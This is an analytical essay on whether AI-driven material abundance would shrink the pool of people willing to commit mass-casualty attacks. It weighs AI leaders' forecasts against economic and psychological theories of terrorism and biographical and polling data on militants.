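# Would Material Abundance from AI Reduce Deliberate Catastrophic Misuse?

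## The claim that prosperity would leave fewer people seeking mass harm

Material abundance means that AI and automation make most goods and services cheap enough for nearly everyone to live well by today's standards. Several people who build or finance AI expect it within decades, and at least one expects it to remove a major source of conflict. A related but stronger claim is that fewer people in a prosperous world would want to use powerful technology for mass killing.

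Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause deaths or destruction on a very large scale. Its likelihood depends on what would-be attackers can do and how many of them there are. The willing pool is the people who would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they had the ability. Safeguards on AI models and controls on dangerous materials limit what attackers can do. Abundance would affect the size of the willing pool, and if the effect were strong enough, AI would make attackers rarer while also making them more capable. The question concerns individuals and non-state groups, because wars between states have other causes and need other evidence.

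The best case for the claim is that people with a good income, a family and decades of healthy life ahead have a lot to lose by attacking strangers, and less to be angry about. If nearly everyone lived like that, fewer people would be open to recruitment or fall into despair. Some would-be killers would surely remain, but if only a handful of people are both willing and able, even two or three fewer would noticeably reduce the danger. An essay on life in 2040, Imagining the Digital Future's *humans scarcity mindset inhibits our willingness to embrace abundance*, comes close to making this claim outright. In its hopeful scenario for an "age of abundance", ordinary people are less likely to die in war, in a personal attack or at the hands of a small terrorist group. The essay adds that being able to produce such a world does not make it likely.

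### Who holds which part

The best-known AI leaders have made parts of this argument, but none has quite made all of it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that scarcity leads to conflict. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him what "radical abundance" meant. Hassabis said that if AI helps to deliver fusion, optimal batteries or superconductors, energy would cost almost nothing, desalination plants would end water shortages, and rocket fuel made from sea water would make asteroid mining possible. He argued that when resources are limited, dealings between people end up zero-sum, so that one side gains only what another loses. He said of scarcity, "It's not the only source, but it's a major source of conflict". Perrigo objected that land is finite and that someone will still get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis conceded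 that people would "probably" still want power, and left that problem to politics.

Earlier in the same interview, Hassabis named "would-be bad actors", from individuals up to rogue nations, as one of his two main worries about AI. His example was someone using a system built to find cures to find toxins instead. He did not suggest that abundance would reduce the number of such actors, and his reasoning about scarcity does not directly support that idea. It applies to parties fighting over something both want, such as water or oil, but someone who wants to kill many strangers is usually not competing for a resource.

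In the July 2026 interview behind The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted "amazing abundance" within ten years, enough to make money meaningless, with governments sending everyone cheques as a "universal high income". He also predicted civil war in Britain within twenty years, which he attributed to an influx of people whose ideas he considers opposed to Western beliefs, so he evidently does not think abundance prevents political violence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk also warned that a society in which everybody can have whatever they want may face social unrest and a deeper crisis of meaning.

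Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, describes in his 2024 essay for Khosla Ventures, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, an economy so productive that it could pay every citizen enough to live better than today's minimum, provided governments redistribute the proceeds. Without such policies, he expects that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. When Musk's forecast drew mockery in 2026, Khosla replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Lichtenberg points out that both men have large financial stakes in the technology. Khosla's only comment on violence is a bracketed aside, in a passage about surveillance, that with AI "the reasons for crime might even diminish".

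Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees most directly with this claim. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asks what would follow if disease, poverty and inequality all fell sharply, and answers that people would still be a threat to each other. Amodei called the historical tendency of economic development to bring democracy and peace "a very loose trend". He saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace in the structural way that he expects it to favour health and relieve poverty, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. Most of the passage deals with rival states and autocracy, so it bears only indirectly on lone attackers, whose motive and ability Amodei takes up in a 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It still shows that someone who firmly believes AI will bring prosperity may not expect that prosperity to bring peace.

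### The older claim about poverty and terrorism

The idea predates the AI industry's version. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, political leaders argued that fighting poverty would help to fight terrorism. James Wolfensohn, then president of the World Bank, was the most persistent. In November 2001 he told trade ministers that growth and poverty reduction had never mattered so much for world stability and peace (*Statement by Mr James D. Wolfensohn*, 2001). The following February, he said in Atlanta that rich nations had to do more against poverty to win the fight against terrorism, according to the Georgia news site AccessWDUN.

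His wording changed with the occasion. CBS News quoted him in March 2002 saying that "bombs and brigades alone" would not create a safer world. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that he said in the same speech that poverty does not itself lead to violence, though it can be a breeding ground for it. By October, the American broadcaster VOA reported, he was describing the widening income gap between rich and poor as the obstacle to peace. Ending poverty and narrowing the income gap are different goals, and a country can achieve one without the other.

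In *Remarks at the Inter-American Development Bank* on 14 March 2002, President George W. Bush (2002) said that "Poverty doesn't cause terrorism" and that most of the September 11 plotters had grown up in comfort. He still held that prosperity helps to defeat terror, because lasting poverty and oppression can lead to despair, and a government too poor to police its own territory can end up sheltering terrorists, as Afghanistan's had. On 22 March, in *Remarks to the United Nations Financing for Development Conference in Monterrey, Mexico*, Bush (2002) shortened this argument to "hope is an answer to terror".

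The two routes affect AI misuse differently. Despair would change how many people want to attack, while a government's control of its territory changes how easily a group can train and hide. That control matters a good deal for an organisation with camps, but much less for one person working at home on a laptop.

Both men were asking for aid money at the time. Wolfensohn wanted rich countries to double their aid, and Bush was announcing a fund that would raise American aid by $5 billion a year. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková tested the poverty claim in 2002, found little support for it, and saw a danger in using it to justify aid. NBER's *Poverty and Low Education Don't Cause Terrorism* (2002) summarised their argument that donors might lose interest once the threat receded, and that some groups might even turn to terrorism to attract aid.

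### The causal chain

For abundance to reduce catastrophic misuse, five things have to happen in order: AI raises output, the gains reach people, those people feel better off, fewer of them want mass harm, and fewer attacks follow. If any one of them fails, abundance won't reduce misuse.

The claim AI leaders make most confidently is that AI will raise output. In June 2026, Hassabis told a Stanford audience that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster (McDowell, 2026). But Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Hassabis places the golden era ten to fifteen years off, after a turbulent transition, and Hassabis told Perrigo that the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades. Chatbots can help attackers long before the infrastructure for abundance is built.

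Khosla's condition matters because the gains may not reach people, and Amodei shares some of that doubt. He is less sure that AI can fix growth and inequality than that it can invent things, because corruption, weak institutions and human choices constrain economies. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in developing countries would raise the African figure to China's present level in five to ten years, but he says this will not happen by default. He also expects some people to refuse the benefits, much as some refuse vaccines. People hostile enough to modern technology to refuse its benefits may be among those it is most important to reach.

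People can become better off without feeling better off. Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than one deserves or than a comparison group has, whatever one's absolute living standard. A family whose income doubles while its neighbours' income triples may feel poorer. Material abundance also cannot make positional goods, such as rank or fame, available to everyone, because their value depends on others having less of them. Hassabis admits that people will still want power, and power over others is positional almost by definition.

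The case that abundance would reduce catastrophic misuse depends most on the step from contentment to fewer people wanting mass harm, and the AI leaders say least about that step. The usual argument for it is based on opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing violence, such as income, freedom, family life or life itself. People with richer lives have more to lose, so the argument works for those who weigh that loss. Determining how many of those who seek mass killing do so requires evidence rather than imagining what a contented person would do.

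Even a smaller willing pool need not mean fewer attacks. As a rough sketch, write

*expected successful attacks per year = W × p*

where *W* is the number of people in the willing pool and *p* is the average chance that one of them attempts an attack in a given year and succeeds. Abundance is supposed to lower *W*. AI may meanwhile raise *p* through uplift, the increase in a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task that comes from access to an AI system. If *W* halves while *p* triples, attacks rise by half.

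The average *p* also doesn't show who is in the pool, and so the number of attacks and the number of catastrophic attacks can change by different proportions. Every kind of attack has an ability threshold, the minimum skill and resources needed for it to succeed. The threshold is very low for a stabbing, but it has so far been very high for an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that kills thousands. In an invented example, 1,000 people are willing to attack, and ten of them could meet the higher threshold. If prosperity dissuades 900 of the others, ordinary attacks might fall by about nine tenths while the catastrophic danger stays the same. If it instead dissuades only five of the ten, the worst risk is halved with almost no change in crime statistics. A general fall in violence therefore doesn't establish that mass killing has become less likely.

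For the same reason, any estimate of the effect needs a threat model that states who might attack, why, by what means and with what chance of success. The claim that prosperity reduces violence leaves out nearly all of these details.

### Four meanings of abundance

People disagree partly because they mean different things by abundance. They use the word in at least four senses, and each leads to a different prediction about the pool of people willing to cause mass harm.

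| Meaning | How it might shrink the willing pool | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average income | Violence costs a person more | Fewer willing people wherever incomes rise, including among the already comfortable |
| No poverty | Destitution and the despair it brings disappear | A fall among the poor, and almost none in families that are already well off |
| Narrower gaps | Relative deprivation eases | A fall only if the gains are widely shared; growth that mainly enriches the owners of AI could enlarge the pool |
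| Better mental health care | Treatment removes illness that feeds the wish to kill | A fall among people whose illness drives them, with or without economic growth |

Musk's forecast is about the total supply of goods, and his universal income would also end poverty. Khosla cares most about who gets the proceeds. Hassabis told Perrigo in 2022 that radical abundance should leave "less room for inequality", but abundance doesn't necessarily narrow income gaps. Average income can rise steeply while the gaps widen, even if the incomes of the poorest also rise.

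Unlike the other factors, mental health care is not really about wealth. Amodei guesses that AI-accelerated research could cure or prevent most mental illness in five to ten years, though psychopathy would be among the harder cases because it seems to involve differences in brain structure. He suspects that better mental health would ease many other social problems, including some that look political or economic. If he is right, AI might reduce the number of people willing to cause mass harm even if greater wealth made no difference. Better treatment would still do little about someone who is mentally well and believes that mass killing is justified.

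A study can therefore support one version of the claim without bearing on the others. Evidence that most attackers come from comfortable homes would weaken the claim about ending poverty, but not the claims about resentment or illness, since people from comfortable homes can still be ill or resent those who are richer.

### Why terrorism research, and where it fits badly

There is no data series on catastrophic AI attacks by private individuals or small groups, so the effect of prosperity on them cannot be estimated directly. The nearest substitute is research on terrorism, where scholars have spent decades collecting records of people outside government who planned to kill civilians. Since 1983, the US State Department has defined terrorism as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by sub-national groups or clandestine agents, usually intended to influence an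 audience. NBER counts more than a hundred other definitions.

Terrorism is a better guide than ordinary crime to whether prosperity would leave fewer people seeking mass harm. Economists have linked low incomes to property crime, so Khosla's aside may well hold for theft. But Krueger and Malečková argued that terrorism usually resembles violent political engagement more than theft, and political engagement tends to rise with education and income. Meeting people's material needs would therefore not necessarily weaken their commitment to a cause.

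Terrorism is still only a rough proxy for seeking mass harm. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, and someone who plants a small bomb may have different motives from someone who wants millions to die. The State Department's definition also requires a political motive, which excludes a person who simply wants to destroy as much as possible. An attacker who hopes to influence an audience also has a reason not to kill so many people that no audience remains.

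A selection effect may also distort the evidence, because successful attackers can differ from the wider group of people willing to attack. Terrorist organisations may prefer educated operatives, who pass more easily in a foreign country, and turn poorer volunteers away. The attackers on record would then be relatively prosperous even if most people willing to attack were poor. AI could weaken this filter by giving rejected volunteers some of the help that once came only from an organisation, and past attackers would then be an unreliable guide to future ones.

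Finally, every study covers only incomes that people have actually had. Researchers can compare Lebanon with Germany, or a poor district with a rich one, but they have never observed a society in which nearly everyone lives well without working. A pattern that holds between $2,000 and $75,000 a year may change at higher incomes.

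## Theories of how wealth, status and belief affect the choice of violence

The opportunity-cost argument comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit a crime when they expect it to leave them better off, by their own standards, than spending the same time and resources on something else. In this account, criminals may want the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

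In Becker's model, the number of offences depends on the chance of conviction, the severity of the punishment, and other influences, including legal income and willingness to break the law. Higher legal income makes crime less attractive, and it also means that an offender loses more earnings while in prison. Becker counted psychological as well as monetary gains among the benefits of an offence, so the model can also cover someone who kills for a cause or out of hatred.

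### What a tenfold rise in income would deter

In the simplest version for mass killing, a person attacks if *V*, the value they put on the act, is greater than *C*, their opportunity cost. Suppose that the attacker is certain to die and would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Suppose too that the utility of each year is the natural logarithm of that year's income, and that life on $500 a year is no better than death. Then

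*C = 40 × ln(income ÷ $500)*

*C* is about 55 for someone on $2,000 a year and about 148 for someone on $20,000. Any tenfold rise in income increases *C* by the same amount, 40 × ln 10, or about 92.

Someone who values the attack at 100 would carry it out on $2,000 a year but not on $20,000. Someone who values it at 30 would not attack at either income, and someone who values it at 500 would attack at both. The rise in income therefore changes the behaviour only of people who value the attack at between 55 and 148. Because the logarithm flattens out, deterring those who value it at between 148 and about 240 would take an income of $200,000.

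How much abundance reduces the willing pool then depends on how many of its members are in the band, which nobody has measured. For illustration, suppose that everyone in a small group places some value on mass killing, and that these values follow an exponential distribution, so higher values are rarer. If the average value is 92, a tenfold rise in income removes about 63% of those who would otherwise attack. If the average is 920, it removes about 10%.

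The result also depends on the assumption that the attacker is certain to die. For an attacker who expects a nine in ten chance of escaping unharmed, the expected loss is only a tenth of *C*, so the tenfold rise adds about 9 units to it instead of 92. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. If would-be mass killers respond the same way, a technology that made anonymous attacks easier could undo much of the deterrent effect of higher incomes.

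Longer lives might deter more people than higher incomes would. At $20,000 a year, raising the remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80 adds another 148 to *C*, more than the tenfold rise in income added. But the formula assumes that income is what makes life worth living. For a person who finds life unbearable for other reasons, death may be no loss at any income.

The opportunity-cost model predicts that fewer people will be willing to attack wherever incomes rise, with the largest drop among those who were nearly indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If people who gained income and security by chance were just as ready to attack as similar people who gained nothing, that would be strong evidence against the model.

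### Wealth also pays for attacks

The income that gives people something to lose can also help them to attack, because savings buy equipment, training and time away from work. The model can include this effect of greater means by multiplying *V* by the chance of success, *s*. A person then attacks only if *s × V* is greater than *C*. For example, someone who values a successful attack at 1,000 and has an income of $2,000 a year might have a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth 50 to them, less than the 55 they would forfeit, so they don't attack. On $20,000 a year, their chance might rise to 20%. The attempt is then worth 200, more than the 148 they would forfeit, so they attack.

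That person was in the willing pool at both incomes, since they would have attacked either time if success had been certain, but wealth changed whether they acted. In the earlier formula, *W × p*, the means effect can raise *p* even while opportunity cost lowers *W*. The effect matters most for attacks with a high ability threshold. Abundance could also produce this effect without making anyone rich, because when most goods and services are cheap, many of the things an attacker needs are cheap too, unless governments restrict them.

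Evidence against the means effect would show that rich and poor people with the same motives attempt equally difficult attacks at the same rate and succeed at the same rate.

### Why recruits can differ from volunteers

Members of violent groups have often been better educated than the people around them, whereas opportunity-cost theory predicts that those with the most to lose will hold back. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) reconciles the two with a model in which people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer. The organisation then screens volunteers for quality, so its members are educated even though a lack of economic opportunity drives people to volunteer.

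The people who join a terrorist group can differ greatly from those who volunteer for it. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 2,000 are well educated. In an ordinary year, 1% of the educated adults and 5% of the rest volunteer, which gives the group 20 educated volunteers and 400 others. The group has room for 20 people and takes the educated ones. Educated adults were one-fifth as likely as the rest to volunteer, but because every member is educated, someone who studied only the members might conclude that education breeds terrorism.

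If a recession doubles both volunteering rates, the group has 40 educated volunteers for its 20 places and can take the abler half. If prosperity instead halves the original rates, only ten educated people volunteer, and the group has to fill its other ten places from the other volunteers. The group stays the same size in each case, but the competence of its members changes. A large enough fall in volunteering would leave places empty.

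The model therefore predicts that general wealth would mean fewer volunteers and less capable attackers. Bueno De Mesquita, in a passage that Harris Public Policy (2019) reproduced, wrote that groups that choose from a large supply of volunteers can find better qualified suicide attackers in bad economic times. The economists Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor tested this prediction on all Palestinian suicide attackers from 2000 to 2006 and found that the average attacker's skill rose when the economy was weak, according to The Economist's *Exploding misconceptions*.

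That finding fits the screening model, but it comes from a single conflict, and hard times might also have changed who volunteered. The direct test would compare the people a group accepted with those it turned away. If the rejected volunteers were as well educated as the recruits, screening could not explain the members' education.

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a government crackdown discourages people from volunteering by making attacks less effective, but it also encourages them by damaging the economy and hardening opposition to the government. A country could therefore grow richer and still produce more volunteers if it also became more repressive.

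Organisations screen their members, but nobody screens a person who acts alone, so if the model is right, lone attackers should resemble the volunteers more than the members and be less capable than the members on average.

### Educated attackers who care about the next generation

Jean-Paul Azam, an economist at the University of Toulouse, offered another explanation, in which educated people really are more willing. Azam (2003), in *Suicide-Bombing as Inter-Generational Investment*, treats an attack as something like saving for one's children. The attacker gives up consumption now to improve the chance that the next generation will enjoy some shared benefit, such as national independence or control of an oil field. In Azam's model a person puts resources into bombing if

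*δ × ψ > γ × u′(y)*

On the left, *δ* is how much the person cares about the next generation, and *ψ* is how much a little more bombing would improve that generation's expected welfare. On the right, *γ* is the cost of each unit of bombing, and *u′(y)* is the satisfaction from the last dollar of an income *y*. The last dollar matters less to a richer person, so the right-hand side falls as income rises. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, as in the earlier example, a tenfold rise in income cuts *u′(y)* to a tenth. Bombing therefore increases with wealth in Azam's model, which is a formal version of the means effect.

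Suicide bombing is the extreme case, in which the attacker gives up all their own consumption. A strictly logarithmic utility function would rule it out, because the value of additional consumption would rise without limit as consumption approached zero. Azam rejected that assumption, arguing that many parents have knowingly died to save their children.

Prosperity has two opposing effects in this model. It raises *y*, which encourages bombing, but it also raises *γ*, because Azam thinks an attacker's main sacrifice is the life he puts at risk, and someone with a better life has more to lose. Education also has opposing effects. It increases earnings, and Azam suggests that educated people care more about the future, partly because of their education and partly because patient people are more willing to spend years studying.

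Azam inferred that people who live on capital should be more involved in terrorism than well-paid employees, who lose earnings when they take time off to fight. A universal income would put most people in the position of those who live on capital, with money to spend and no wage to lose. They would still lose their lives in a suicide attack, so the concern that a universal income would increase terrorism applies mainly to attacks they expect to survive.

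Abundance could also weaken the motive for violence. The cheap desalination that Hassabis hopes for might settle a dispute over an aquifer, but it would make no difference to one over independence. Azam proposed that aid should either make the next generation's benefit depend less on bombing, for example through political concessions, or pay for things that bombing would spoil, such as a tourist industry.

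The theory explains most catastrophic misuse poorly, because someone who kills to benefit future generations has a reason to leave them a world worth living in. It would fail even for ordinary terrorism if attackers cared no more than their neighbours about what happens after they die, or if they kept attacking just as before once the next generation's benefit was secure.

*Why Suicide-Terrorists Get Educated, and What to Do About It* (Azam, 2010) offers a later model, without attackers' concern for their descendants, to explain why people who may die in an attack get an education. In the model, education gives people access to better jobs and may also change their view of the world. Each graduate discovers how much they value a terrorist mission, in money terms, and compares that with the wage for skilled work. If the wage exceeds the highest value anyone places on a mission, no one chooses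 to become an attacker.

That is the most encouraging result in this literature, but it depends on Azam's assumption that there is a highest value. If some people would refuse any salary, a higher wage reduces the supply of attackers without ending it.

In Azam's model, stronger demand for skilled workers raises wages, which reduces the share of graduates who choose violence, but it also draws more people into education. In a divided society, where studying is much more expensive for people who have so far been excluded, few extra students enrol and wages rise a lot, so terrorism falls. In an egalitarian society, many more people enrol and wages rise less, so the number of terrorists can rise. If AI unexpectedly reduced demand for graduates who had already finished their studies, the model would predict more terrorists, however cheap goods had become.

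Azam's model would also explain the pattern that Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor found, because in it a weak economy pushes educated people towards violence directly. Their result therefore doesn't distinguish Azam's explanation from Bueno de Mesquita's. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the rejected volunteers should be less educated than the population, while in Azam's the uneducated never volunteer.

### Groups that demand sacrifice

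In *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, Berman and Laitin (2008) asked why certain religious groups are much deadlier than their rivals. They argued that finding people willing to die is easier than outsiders suppose, and that the harder problem is preventing other members from defecting, since one informer can expose a whole network.

Their solution is a "club" that supplies its members with things they cannot get elsewhere. Where the government and markets work badly, people depend on such groups for schooling, health care, safety and help in bad times. Members provide these services without pay, so those with good outside jobs have less time to give. Strict rules about dress and consumption make outside earnings less useful. Large sacrifices on entry keep out people who are not committed or who have better options elsewhere. Those who remain would lose much more than they would gain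 by leaving, so they are reliable accomplices.

To test the idea, Berman and Laitin compared three groups with similar beliefs about holy war. Hamas and Hezbollah, which ran extensive social services, carried out more lethal suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which did not. The sample is small, and the groups also differed in size and foreign backing, but their similar beliefs make it hard to attribute the difference to theology.

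On this theory, abundance should help as long as it reaches people through working markets and public services. Members who could find good schools and doctors outside the group would no longer fear expulsion. Money that flows through the group can have the opposite effect. In earlier research on ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose communities are peaceful but of the same general type, Berman found that subsidies increased the sacrifices members made. Within two decades, men were staying in full-time religious study for over ten years longer, and women were having more than one extra child on average. The effect of AI wealth could therefore depend as much on who distributes it as on how much there is.

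The club model would be weakened if groups that provided no services, in countries with good public services, proved just as disciplined and deadly. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka show that religion is not essential, since they were nominally atheist and carried out more suicide attacks than any other group in the 1980s. The model also explains little about lone attackers, who have no accomplices to keep loyal.

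### Expectations that rise with income

In all of these models, what people own or could earn affects what they do, but the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr doubted that absolute living standards mattered much. His 1970 book *Why Men Rebel* traced political violence to relative deprivation, the gap between what people feel entitled to and what they think they can get or keep. The gap can open when conditions worsen while expectations stay the same, when expectations rise while conditions stay the same, or when a long improvement stalls after people have come to count on it. How angry people become depends on what they are missing. Someone who cannot afford the car they feel they deserve will be less angry than someone whose political party the government has outlawed.

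Under Gurr's theory, universal wealth could increase or reduce anger, depending on what people expected. A worker who earns $20,000 but expected $25,000 falls short by a fifth. If AI raises those earnings to $200,000 while talk of a golden age raises the expectation to $400,000, the shortfall grows to half. The theory would then predict more anger in a population ten times richer. AI leaders' forecasts could contribute to that anger, since people promised abundance within ten years may be disappointed if it hasn't arrived by then.

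The American urban riots of the 1960s are a standard example. Walker and Smith write in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* that the riots followed a period of economic and political gains for minorities, which raised expectations faster than conditions improved. But they also call the idea seductive as an after-the-fact explanation and say that research on it has progressed only fitfully. The difficulty is that people choose whom they compare themselves with. Most working women, for instance, compare themselves with other working women, not with their male colleagues. A researcher who picks the comparison group after a riot can therefore nearly always find a gap that seems to explain it.

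A fair test has to measure expectations before violence happens. The theory would be wrong if violence then followed absolute income and was unrelated to the gap between what people expected and what they had. Some researchers think the theory already fits the evidence poorly. The reference article *Relative Deprivation* names Paul Collier, Anke Hoeffler, James Fearon and David Laitin among those who attribute rebellion more to greed than to grievance, and Berman and Laitin cite a finding by Fearon and Laitin that grievances do not predict insurgency. But that evidence concerns where civil wars break out. Grievances may be too common to explain which countries have wars and still help explain which individuals turn violent.

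Forty years later, in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr still wanted to start from individuals and what they resent, but had come to prefer the softer terms "grievances" and "sense of injustice". These terms also cover people who are angry on behalf of others. A rich student can feel a strong sense of injustice about the treatment of people on another continent, and a higher income would not relieve it.

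### Rank and fame

The idea that growth cannot supply positional goods to everyone goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", he counted distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership among these goods, and argued that as people's other wants are met, extra output does less and less to give them what they still lack.

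Hirsch was writing about consumption, but the argument extends to anyone who sees violence as a way to become important. In 356 BC a man burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus, did not try to escape, and admitted that he had done it to make a name for himself. Azam mentions him as the source of the term "Herostratos syndrome", for infamous crimes committed for glory. This kind of notoriety is a positional good, because a killer who wants to be the worst in history has to outdo the previous one, regardless of how much either of them earned.

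Applied to violence, Hirsch's argument predicts that such crimes would survive universal wealth and make up a larger share of the crimes that remained. It is less clear whether they would also become more frequent. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, accepts that status could matter more to people as their other needs are met. But it points out that prices also change, which may more than cancel this effect, so there is no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. If everyone can spend more on competing for status, competing gets more expensive and some people drop out.

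People may also stop competing on a single scale. A society with plenty of leisure could have thousands of small groups, such as chess clubs and choirs, and someone with little status in one may be admired in another. If violence for fame fell steadily as countries grew richer, with no change in media coverage or policing to explain it, the extension of Hirsch's argument to killing would look wrong.

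### The wish to matter

*Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines the quest for significance as the need to have social worth, which means feeling respected and mattering to others. People can meet this need without beating anyone. Applied to violent extremism, the theory has three parts: the need itself, a narrative that presents violence for a cause as a way to meet it, and a network of people who believe the narrative. Humiliation, failure or the chance to become a hero may awaken the need.

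The need to feel significant is nearly universal but very rarely leads to killing, so the narrative and the network must explain much of why a few people turn to violence. Jasko, Webber and colleagues, in *Social Context Moderates the Effects of Quest for Significance on Violent Extremism*, found that the need's effect depends on a person's social surroundings. Obaidi and Kunst (2025), in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, still treat the need as a core psychological driver of violent extremism.

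The effect of abundance would depend on where people get their sense of worth. A job provides pay and, for many people, the knowledge that they are needed, but a universal income replaces only the pay. If AI did most useful work, some people might live in comfort but feel superfluous, which is close to the crisis of meaning that Musk warned about. The number of people willing to cause mass harm could then grow. Others might find more worth in raising children or looking after neighbours than they did in their jobs. Kruglanski's theory is compatible with either outcome, so it can't predict the effect of abundance from wealth alone.

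The theory makes a sharper prediction about individuals. Among people who share the same violent ideology and have the same friends, those who have recently been humiliated, or who see a chance of glory, should be more likely to act. If they aren't, the need for significance adds nothing to an explanation based on ideology and friends. The theory also implies that a respected but badly paid role should prevent more violence than a larger payment that brings no respect, whereas the simple opportunity-cost model implies the reverse.

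### Joining for the company

*What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms, 2008) argues that terrorists are rational but use terrorism mainly to form strong emotional ties with one another. The dominant view among scholars, which Abrahms called the strategic model, was that people turn to terrorism when they expect it to achieve more politically, after subtracting the costs, than other forms of protest. If that were right, a group would give up terrorism when it kept failing, and disband once its cause was won. Abrahms concluded that terrorist groups do not behave this way.

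If Abrahms is right, making everyone rich would reduce terrorism only as far as it made people less lonely. It might reduce loneliness by giving people more time with friends, or increase it if they stopped working and lost the colleagues who were their only regular company. Political concessions would do little, because the political cause is not what holds members of terrorist groups together. This is nearly the opposite of Azam's advice.

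In a quick reply to Abrahms, Chenoweth (2009) and several co-authors welcomed his challenge to rational-choice accounts but thought he went too far in rejecting strategic models without enough evidence. They argued that behaviour that looks senseless for the organisation as a whole can make strategic sense given the rivalries and pressures inside it. For example, a leader may keep a hopeless campaign going to protect their own position rather than a circle of friends.

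Evidence about who joins and who leaves would help test Abrahms's account. The account would be weaker if people with many close friends outside the group joined as readily as isolated people did, or if members drifted away once the political goal was out of reach, even though their friends were staying. It explains least about people who plan an attack alone and tell nobody. Even within groups, members who chiefly value each other's company have a strong reason to avoid any attack that might kill them all.

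## Biographical records of people who joined violent groups

If poverty pushes people into violence, poor people should make up a larger share of violent groups than of the communities those groups recruit from. Krueger and Malečková (2003) tested this in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, using life histories of Lebanese fighters and Israeli settlers as well as Palestinian opinion polls.

### Hezbollah's dead

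Hezbollah, a Shiite movement formed in Lebanon in 1982 to fight the Israeli occupation of the south, printed articles about its dead fighters in its weekly newspaper. Eli Hurvitz of Tel Aviv University drew on these articles to write biographies of 129 members of the military wing who died between 1982 and 1994, possibly a third of the wing. Krueger and Malečková compared these men with 120,796 people aged 15 to 38 in a 1996 Lebanese government survey.

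The fighters were less likely than the general population to have been poor (28%, compared with 33%) and more likely to have attended secondary school or university (47%, compared with 38%). None was illiterate, compared with 6% of the population. But they were also more likely to have no schooling on record beyond reading and writing (22%, compared with 7%). Most of the fighters died before they were 26. Krueger and Malečková noted that the fighters were younger than the comparison group and thought that matching ages exactly would have widened the gap in schooling.

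The poverty figure is much less certain than it would be with a full sample of 129, because the biographies revealed the economic background of only 50 men. Of those 50, 14 (28 per cent) were classed as poor, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The comparison also uses two different measures of poverty. Krueger and Malečková often had to infer the fighters' poverty from details such as a father's occupation, while the government survey used 11 indicators, including heating, water supply and car ownership.

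They then estimated how well poverty and schooling predicted whether someone was among the dead fighters. Across Lebanon, neither had a statistically significant effect once they allowed for age and region. Region matters because 42% of the fighters came from Beirut, where living standards are higher than in the rest of the country. When they compared the fighters only with people in Beirut and six mainly Shiite districts, which is closer to the population Hezbollah recruits from, poor people had about 40% lower odds of being among the fighters than people who were not poor. They acknowledged that this estimate looks more precise than it is because they filled gaps in the biographies with averages.

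Krueger and Malečková called the findings "suggestive, but not definitive". Only three of the men died in suicide bombings. The men most often died while attacking a military post, which many people would call guerrilla warfare rather than terrorism. Foot soldiers may also have been overrepresented among the dead, in which case the military wing as a whole was better educated than the sample. On the other hand, a party newspaper has reason to make its martyrs look accomplished.

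### Settlers and opinion polls

The Israeli evidence is thinner. Between 1980 and 1984, a network of settlers known as the Jewish Underground killed 23 Palestinians and injured 191. It tried to kill three Palestinian mayors and made unsuccessful attempts to blow up the Dome of the Rock, one of Islam's holiest shrines. Krueger and Malečková listed 27 people closely involved, relying mainly on a book by one of them. The list includes teachers, engineers, entrepreneurs, a chemist, a computer programmer and a combat pilot. An earlier draft, *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (2002), described the attackers as "overwhelmingly from high-paying occupations". Krueger and Malečková did not compare the 27 systematically with other Israelis, so the list can't establish that well-paid people were more likely to join. But it does show that a group with a good deal to lose was prepared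 to attack a target whose destruction might have started a much larger conflict.

The polls came from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, a think tank in Ramallah. The center interviewed 1,357 adults in the West Bank and Gaza Strip in December 2001, during the second Palestinian uprising, or intifada.

| Occupation | Support armed attacks on Israeli targets | Think some circumstances justify terrorism for political goals |
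|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% | 41% |
| Merchants, farmers and professionals | 87% | 43% |
| Housewives | 82% | 36% |
| Labourers, craftsmen and employees | 81% | 35% |
| Unemployed | 74% | 38% |

Support for armed attacks also rose with schooling, from 72% of people who could not read to 86% of those with secondary education. The unemployed were less supportive than merchants and professionals, the opposite of what one would expect if poverty were the source of support.

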